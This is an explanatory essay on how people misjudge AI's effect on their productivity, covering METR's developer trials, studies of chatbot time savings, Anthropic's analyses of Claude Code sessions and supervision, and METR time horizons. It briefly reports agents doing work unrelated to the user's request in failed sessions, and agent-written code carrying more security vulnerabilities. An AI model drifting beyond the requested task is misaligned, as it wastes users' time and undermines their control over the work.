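Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

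The 19% comes from this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. β compares tasks with and without AI that developers had expected to take equally long by hand. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Developers reported their own times, and screen recordings gave nearly the same result.

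The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. People can also be too pessimistic about AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants underestimated their gain from AI, putting it at about 35%.

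### Knowledge the AI lacked

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to work without it, so the option should hardly have slowed anyone who knew when AI helped. Yet they prompted an AI in about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers analysed.

The other causes were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliable output, and knowledge that the developers had but the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and a rejected suggestion still took time to request and read. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand.

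AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had often done before, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, who maintained a specialised part of the code, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". But AI could help a great deal with unfamiliar tasks. Another developer, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change), thought AI had saved three hours.

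Much of what such experts know isn't written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving compatibility with older versions. The model had no access to this information, and the developer found that sort of thing "very hard to give" as context. This is another example of the cold start problem.

The evidence on familiarity is moderate. The researchers collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and they warn that the study was too small for many such comparisons. The evidence on the AI's missing knowledge comes mainly from what developers said, and those developers had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The two causes are also hard to separate, because both grow with the years a developer spends on a project.

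The data make several simpler explanations for the slowdown less likely. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slower with AI, and hardly anyone cheated. It is less clear whether practice helps. AI was no more helpful to developers with up to 50 hours of Cursor experience than to beginners. The only developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but after publication another developer corrected their hours to over 100. Including that developer's tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero.

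Some of the lost time may have been avoidable. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that stored instructions would have prevented some of the trouble, but admits being "lazy about writing" them. The developer was also struck by how much more capable models had become since February 2025.

### When developers would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see what the newer tools had changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that it followed the same plan as the first, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and a growing share didn't want to do half their work without them.

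Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they were not submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long either job had taken.

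AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was likely larger, because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much larger.

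The group has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how long the task would take without AI.

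Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the slowdown has ended, at least at the companies that use AI most. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR researchers estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration, although their estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

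### Twenty-four simple tasks

The developers were specialists using new tools on difficult code. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar misjudgement among ordinary Americans doing very easy tasks. They ran three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 tasks, an easy and a harder version of each of 12 types. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, and writing a thank-you message. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes by hand. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, already an old model by 2026.

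In one study, some participants predicted how much time and mental effort tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Others did the tasks after being randomly assigned to use the chatbot or work alone. Participants rated effort on a 7-point scale.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Measured time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
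| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The 7.5-second saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easy versions AI made people about 10 seconds slower. People predicted quite well how long they would take alone, so almost all of their error was in predicting how long they would take with AI. Writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than people expected the whole task to take with AI, even though 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions. The participants seem to have largely forgotten the time needed to explain the task to the AI first.

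People also used AI more than predicted. In another study, participants who were free to choose used it for 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

The third study tested whether using AI would correct these expectations. Participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks either with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. At the end, both groups leaned towards agreeing that working alone was faster, but those who had started with AI agreed less. The two groups' judgements of effort did not differ measurably.

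Two tasks were therefore enough to change what people did next, at least for a few minutes. Yu and colleagues accept that this could be inertia, as with the plant operators. The effect on beliefs is harder to interpret because participants gave their opinions about time after choosing, so those who had chosen AI may have been defending their choice.

### The missing comparison

The time AI saves on a task is the time the task would have taken by hand minus the time it took with AI, but the user sees only the time with AI. Someone who has done a hundred tasks with AI may know how long they take with it and still be guessing how long they would take by hand. Practice with AI doesn't improve that guess, and may make it worse if the person gradually forgets how the work goes without help.

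Suppose a developer thinks a job would take 100 minutes by hand, expects it to take 76 with AI, and finishes in 119. The developer can't tell from this whether the AI slowed them down or the job was harder than it looked. If the job would have taken 160 minutes by hand, the AI saved them 41 minutes.

The developers in METR's trial could compare their work with and without AI better than most users can, because random assignment made them do nearly half their tasks without it. But task times varied too much for the comparison to help. Judging from the width of the trial's confidence interval, around a third of tasks took either less than about half the time their forecasts implied or more than about 1.8 times as long. With only about 15 tasks each, even a developer who kept perfect records could easily have found that AI cut the time by a third, or doubled it, when the true effect was a 19%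 slowdown. To distinguish a slowdown of that size from random variation, a developer would need to do roughly 100 tasks with AI and 100 without, which would take more than 400 hours. A developer who began by expecting AI to save 24% of their time therefore had little evidence from their own work to change their mind.

Accuracy is easier to learn about than time, because people can check their own answer and the AI's against the same correct one, as they did in the forecasting experiments. They can't compare times in the same way, because after doing a task with or without AI, they are no longer new to it when they try the other way. In Yu and colleagues' third study, the opening tasks gave each person experience of working with AI or alone, not both, so it is not surprising that neither kind of experience made people less keen on AI than those who had started with no tasks.

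Knowing what other people have measured might help developers judge how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

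The same respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was recording a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial involved mostly different people and the survey asked about value rather than speed. Still, after another year of use, the typical respondent did not think the early tools had been a waste of time.

AI can also be used to estimate how long work would have taken without it. Epoch AI asked three models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change accepted into the code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's output came to more than 24 hours of such work. These estimates are only as good as the models' judgement, and they can overstate the benefit because people use AI for some tasks they would otherwise not have done. For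 that reason, METR (2026) treats the time saved in a similar analysis of coding-agent records as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

### Less effort instead of less time

Perhaps users don't mind being slower if the work is easier. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many stayed with it only because they misjudged their speed. In Yu and colleagues' randomised comparison, AI reduced the mental effort people reported, and the reduction was about two thirds of what others had predicted. It can be sensible to spend ten more seconds on a dull task to avoid thinking about it, or 20 more minutes on a tedious piece of code at the end of the day.

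This is a good reason not to call every slow use of AI a mistake, but it doesn't explain what people believed. Developers who knowingly traded time for ease would have said that AI made the work slower and more pleasant, but these developers said it made the work faster. In the third study, Yu and colleagues' participants also mostly talked about speed when asked to explain their choices, whether they had used AI or worked alone.

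Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the sense of time depends on how pleasant and how demanding an activity is, so easier work may feel quicker. If so, the comfort of using AI would strengthen the belief that it saves time. For a choir treasurer doing the accounts in the evening, this misjudgment might hardly matter, because two pleasant hours could be better than 100 unpleasant minutes. It matters more if the accounts are due on Friday and the treasurer has set aside only as much time as the work is supposed to take with AI.

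## Who gives up when a coding session goes wrong

Most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using AI even though it had slowed them down. People who drop a tool after a few bad results are harder to study because they leave few records. Some of the best evidence about them comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

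### How Claude sorted the sessions

To protect users' privacy, Claude, rather than a researcher, read the transcripts. It rated the expertise each user showed on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Each rating applies to a task rather than a person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

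Claude also judged whether each person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the work, or the user confirming it had worked. The researchers left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

The researchers counted a session as in trouble if the transcript contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. If a troubled session then failed with no code written, they called it abandoned.

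| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

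These figures compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and control for whether the user had a software job. A software job made little difference in itself. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%.

Abandonment is high among novices and about equally low at all higher levels of expertise. Novices failed completely in 40% of their troubled sessions, and nearly half of those failures left no code. Intermediate and more expert users failed completely in about 20% of theirs, and a quarter to just over a third of those failures left no code.

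### Did they really give up?

Anthropic interprets the 19% as a sign that inexperienced users are more likely to give up, but the transcripts don't show why someone stopped. A failed session may also have produced no code because the person wanted an explanation or a plan. Comparing sessions of the same kind reduces that problem, but it doesn't account for people who closed a muddled session and started a fresh one, which may be sensible. The sample has fewer than two sessions per person on average, so it can't show who came back.

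Whether a session counts as troubled also depends partly on whether the user notices the problem. A novice who can't tell that the code is wrong won't complain, so the session may never be counted as troubled.

Even committed users often object to what an agent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on about half of their prompts. Yet 87.5% of sessions in the whole collection scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. The researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found two common failures. Either the user interrupted and left before the agent had delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request.

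### When a good request counts as expertise

Anthropic's comparison is weaker evidence about people than the word "novice" suggests, because Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript. Precise directions are a sign of expertise, but they also give the agent context that can make it more likely to succeed. The table therefore partly compares well-explained tasks with poorly explained ones. An expert who writes a vague request might get a low rating, and the controls would not correct for this because they cover the task and the user's occupation, not the quality of the request.

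The other two signals have similar problems. Asking Claude to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and also produces the evidence that a verified success requires. Someone who leaves after two short messages has had little chance to show expertise, so some sessions may look like a novice's because the user abandoned them. Rating expertise from the first message alone, or from a person's earlier sessions, would at least keep the outcome from affecting the rating.

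Research on students gives some support to the idea that poor explanations cause failures. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers and found that they struggled both to write and to edit requests for code. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners' requests fail because students lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. Missing information mattered more. This is encouraging for the choir treasurer, who can explain what the hall payment covers even without knowing programming terms.

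The agent could fill in some missing details by asking questions, but it seldom does. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Someone who leaves out an important fact will usually have to work that out from the result.

### What people do after a failure

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, an early study of people without AI expertise writing prompts, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed that participants tended to generalise from single failures. Someone who asks once for a short answer and gets a long one may decide that the model can't give short answers, when another wording would have worked.

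*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven of them used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. Participants usually started by repeating or rewording the request, and one admitted that "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Some added detail or broke the task into smaller steps. When that failed, they started a new conversation, tried a different model or did the job by hand.

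One participant stopped giving feedback if the AI got basic things wrong "more than twice", and another would abandon a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Such short limits can be reasonable when the person could do the job in half an hour. Several participants also found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer even when they could see it was wrong, so trying again might have taken more effort than it sounds.

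The other five participants, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. They were especially likely to give up, often for reasons other than a low opinion of the system. Some hadn't known they could tell it what was wrong, and one pointed out that ChatGPT "never asked me to".

A sample of five people is too small to show how common this belief is. But if it is common, some of the novices who abandon sessions need to learn that they can reply, rather than to trust the system more. In a second study by Sharma and colleagues, 20 people used a chatbot interface designed to make feedback easier. They gave more and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT.

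### The hot stove effect

Stopping after two failures can mislead even someone who interprets each failure correctly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

People tend to repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they rarely find out when they have underrated an option, as with the plant operators who stayed on manual control. Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against risky options and new ones, and an AI agent is often both. A person can develop this bias just by giving up on an option too soon, without the special dislike of a machine's mistakes that algorithm aversion involves.

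Suppose a user makes three tries with an agent and quits if at least two of them fail. If f is the chance that any one try fails, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of quitting = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

The first term is the chance of exactly two failures, which can happen in three orders, and the second is the chance of three failures. The table shows the results for the invented success rates used earlier for a two-minute request and a 15-minute explanation.

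| | Short request | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a try succeeds | 40% | 80% |
| Users who quit after three tries | 65% | 10% |
| Average success rate seen by those who quit | 22% | 31% |
| Average success rate seen by those who stay | 73% | 86% |

Everyone in the table uses the same agent. The 10% who explained fully and quit were unlucky. They saw the agent succeed less than a third of the time, and they will never learn that it would have succeeded on four tries out of five. The people who wrote short requests and stayed were lucky, but after another hundred short requests they will have seen a success rate of about 41%.

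The agent fails most of the time when given a short request, so the 65% who wrote short requests and quit were not especially unlucky. If they kept their requests short because they expected little from the agent, like the doubter in the earlier example, their distrust helped cause the failures that seem to justify it.

Trying more times before quitting helps people who explain the task fully but have bad luck. It does little for people who make short requests. If everyone made ten tries and quit only if at least six failed, the share who quit would fall from 10% to 0.6% among those who explained fully, but only from 65% to 63% among those who didn't. The extra tries would only give the second group better evidence that short requests fail. Changing the request works much better. A user who begins with a short request but explains fully on every try after the first failure would quit only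 26% of the time under the three-try rule.

Denrell and March point out that whatever protects people from rejecting a good option too early also makes them more likely to persist with a bad one. A patient user whose tasks are beyond the agent would waste ten tries instead of three.

Real tries are not independent either. If all three succeeded or failed together because of the same missing fact, 60% of the people who wrote short requests would quit, compared with 20% of those who explained fully. The ratio between the two groups would be smaller than with independent tries, but more of the people who explained fully would quit.

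Anthropic's data suggest much better odds than these invented ones. Counting partial successes as successes, novices failed in 23% of sessions, and intermediate and more expert users in 8 or 9%. If people applied the three-try rule to whole sessions at those rates, about 13% of novices and 2% of the others would quit. Novices would be more than six times as likely to quit, though they fail less than three times as often. But these averages combine people whose sessions nearly always work with people whose sessions often fail, who would quit far more often.

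The bias can appear even when people don't quit altogether. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who keep choosing a disappointing option, but less often. A treasurer who had a bad experience with the agent might still ask it to format a letter now and then. Occasional use would correct a wrong opinion only slowly, and small jobs like formatting might reveal little about whether the agent could do the accounts.

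### Why long-standing users succeed more often

If people who fail tend to leave, the remaining users will look skilled even if nobody has learned anything. This makes it hard to interpret a comparison in *Learning curves*, the March 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since.

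Long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, and about 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal purposes. The report's summary gives the difference as 10%, which would match 5 points only if newer users succeeded about half the time.

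One explanation is that people learn by doing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, long-time users went back and forth with Claude more and were 8.7 points less likely to simply hand over an instruction, as one might expect if they had learned that they didn't have to settle for the first answer. The Decoder concludes that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice.

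Anthropic is more cautious, with good reason, because the researchers compared different people in the same week rather than following the same people as they gained experience. Sign-up date is also a crude measure of practice, since someone who joined a year ago and has used Claude twice counts as a long-standing user. This flaw would tend to hide learning rather than exaggerate it.

The people who signed up early may also have been different from the start. Their typical tasks included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newcomers more often asked for haikus, sports scores or party food. The fall from 5 points to 3 suggests the choice of task accounts for some of the gap. But none of the controls accounts for differences in how well people explain the same task. A programmer who joined in the first month may already have been good at writing precise requests before using Claude.

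Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. To see how much their absence could matter, suppose in the quitting example that half of newcomers write requests that succeed 40% of the time, the other half write requests that succeed 80% of the time, and nobody improves. Newcomers as a group succeed 60% of the time. After three tries, 65% of the first half and 10% of the second have quit, and those who remain succeed 69% of the time. The departures alone create a 9-point gap, about twice what Anthropic found.

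The size of this effect depends on how much people differ. If the two halves succeeded 60% and 80% of the time, the same rule would create a gap of less than 2 points, and the other explanations would have to account for more than half of Anthropic's 4-point gap. Comparing people on the same task would not remove the effect, because in this example they differ only in how they ask.

People probably learn something from months of practice, but the 4-point advantage doesn't measure how much. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from their first session and keep those who leave in the data. If the people who stayed were already doing better in their first week, something other than practice explains part of their advantage. If they then improved faster than newcomers using the same models in the same months, that would be good evidence of learning. Anthropic expects to separate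 these explanations better as it collects more data.

People who quit are missing from other evidence too. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their recent sessions and found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their work. To reduce noise in the measurements, the report excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which probably left out most people who had tried Claude and been disappointed.

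Baumann and colleagues calculated how much abandoned sessions missing from their data could change their results. The sessions they collected had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

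## Claude Code users over hundreds of sessions

People who keep using a coding agent have to decide how closely to supervise it. In late 2025, Claude Code asked the user's permission by default for each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could switch on auto-approve to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervised Claude. It measures experience by the number of sessions and counts interruptions per turn, where a turn is one instruction and the work the agent does in response.

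### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. This suggests that they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to stop it midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Claude Code's users move from approver towards observer. The choir treasurer would make the same move by watching entries appear in the accounts and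 stopping the agent at a wrong one, instead of confirming each entry.

The switch to auto-approve could produce the rise in interruptions without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approve, however experienced they are. If auto-approved turns then grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. These rates are invented to fit the data, and 21% looks high, since Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in only 4.5% of turns in their collection of published sessions. Experienced users probably have other reasons to interrupt. Anthropic mentions that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

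Interruptions are also an incomplete measure of attention, because someone who watches a whole turn and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who has walked away. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes interviews with people who used an interface that displays a coding agent's steps. Instead of watching continuously, they usually started from the conversation, used an overview to find the relevant part of the work, and then looked at the details. Some cared mainly about the final result, while others checked the steps often to feel in control.

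### Giving context along the way

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had received enough help to continue alone (7%), because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

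People stop Claude to add context or correct it in only two or three turns out of a hundred. They correct it much more often after a turn ends. In Baumann and colleagues' data, about 46% of prompts led to a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

Claude also stopped to consult the user, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons were to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), and to ask for passwords or access (12%). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

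Anthropic also reports that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude asking in only about 3% of turns. The two teams may have counted different things. For example, when Claude stops to offer two approaches, one team might count that as a request for clarification and the other might not. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' data may also write clearer requests than most people.

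Instead of giving the kind of long explanation that put off the engineer with the cold start problem, a user can add context during the work. The main advantage is that the user explains only what turns out to matter. For example, if ten facts about a program might be relevant to a task, and each takes a minute and a half to explain, explaining them all in advance takes 15 minutes. A user who instead spends two minutes writing a request, and then three and a half minutes noticing and correcting each mistake, spends 12.5 minutes if the agent lacks three of the facts, but 16 minutes if it lacks four.

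This approach works only if the user notices the mistakes. A programmer will probably see an agent editing the wrong file. The treasurer may not see that the agent has put the whole hall payment in one year, because the entry looks normal. The user also has to monitor the work, which takes up some of the time delegation was supposed to save. One participant in *From Watching to Steering* liked being able to ask about the current state "without having to stop it", an easier way to find out whether the agent needs help.

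When an agent plans first, it reads the code, proposes what to do and waits for an answer, so the user can supply missing facts before it builds anything on a wrong assumption. Users seem to take this chance seriously, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 48 participants, who preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than at the end.

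Users may have to repeat context they gave in an earlier conversation, though some tools now save it. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent that learns when to consult its user, says that Claude Code can accumulate notes on a user's preferences, much as a project's instruction file stores facts about the code. It also reports that developers often learn how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time, which would make it hard for new users to write down that preference in advance.

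### The longest turns

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in Baumann and colleagues'. Anthropic therefore looked at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Baumann and colleagues later measured the same percentile at 55 minutes.

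The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain it, and that users were also coming to trust Claude with more ambitious work. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

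The smooth rise fits this claim but doesn't establish it. If users take weeks to discover what a new model can do, their use will change gradually even when its ability jumps. Each release would then create an overhang, but it might close by itself. The staff figures are weaker support because they don't measure how much of Claude's ability went unused. Staff intervened less as Claude succeeded more, as they should if their trust followed its ability.

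Short turns don't show a lack of trust either. The most common specific purpose that Baumann and colleagues identified was understanding existing code, which accounted for 18% of prompts. Someone who asks what a function does doesn't need the agent to work for 45 minutes, however much they trust it.

### Turn length and time horizons

Anthropic sets its longest turns beside a well-known measure of what models can do, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, averages their successful times, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

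chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of five hours and b set to 1 for illustration, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and a third of those that take ten hours.

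METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, measured by the time a person would need. Anthropic put the 99.9th-percentile turn at about 42 minutes, measured by the time Claude spent. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, so the difference does not necessarily show unused ability. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which is close to the length of the 99.9th-percentile turn.

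A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question or the user interrupts, so one long task may take many turns. METR's tests have no such interruptions and no real consequences. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a user who wants work to succeed four times out of five has good reason to hand over shorter tasks.

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary use in that they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. A horizon therefore measures how well a model does after somebody has explained the task properly. Users often leave out that explanation, so part of the apparent overhang may come from context they haven't supplied.

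Horizons have grown since Anthropic's study. Baumann and colleagues cite a METR estimate of 12 hours for Claude Code, and in May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI research depends on were also becoming harder to measure. METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months. At that pace, a user who formed an opinion a year ago was judging a model with about an eighth of the current horizon.

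The growth trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from 2.2 to 11.5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

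More important for a user, a horizon doesn't identify which tasks will succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its users would have needed to learn which tasks fell into each group. The new results are also uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

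Some evidence suggests that the overhang is much smaller than METR's horizons imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may arise because the extrapolations rely on a separate index of AI capability rather than METR's direct measurements. But if real work is even close to that much harder for models than test tasks, users who delegate modest jobs are judging well.

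Other users may already be delegating too much. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions, and that the share of such sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. The code from these sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves, though the projects may have differed in other ways. Even if there is an overhang on average, with users delegating less than agents could handle, users can still delegate too much in particular cases. To measure the overhang, researchers would have to take tasks that users had kept for themselves, give them to the agent with the context those users had, and see how often it succeeded.

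### What else could raise auto-approval

Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the average could rise gradually even if no individual's trust did. It would rise just as smoothly if each person switched on auto-approve once and left it on, some after 20 sessions and others after 500. Claude Code asked for permission by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approve from the start and taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that the default may explain part of the change.

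The people at the two ends of the graph also differ. The graph covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user would have to start about five a day, weekends included. Many users at that end probably run several sessions at once, which makes it impractical to approve every step whether or not they trust the agent.

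Selection could even account for the whole rise. In the replication of the pasteurising plant, some operators always used the automatic pump and some never did. If a fifth of Claude Code's new users always used auto-approve, the rest never did, and nobody changed, the share would still grow from 20% to 40% if the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Real users are surely less rigid, so selection would have to be stronger to have the same effect. Selection also makes it hard to tell whether long-standing users succeed more often because they have learned.

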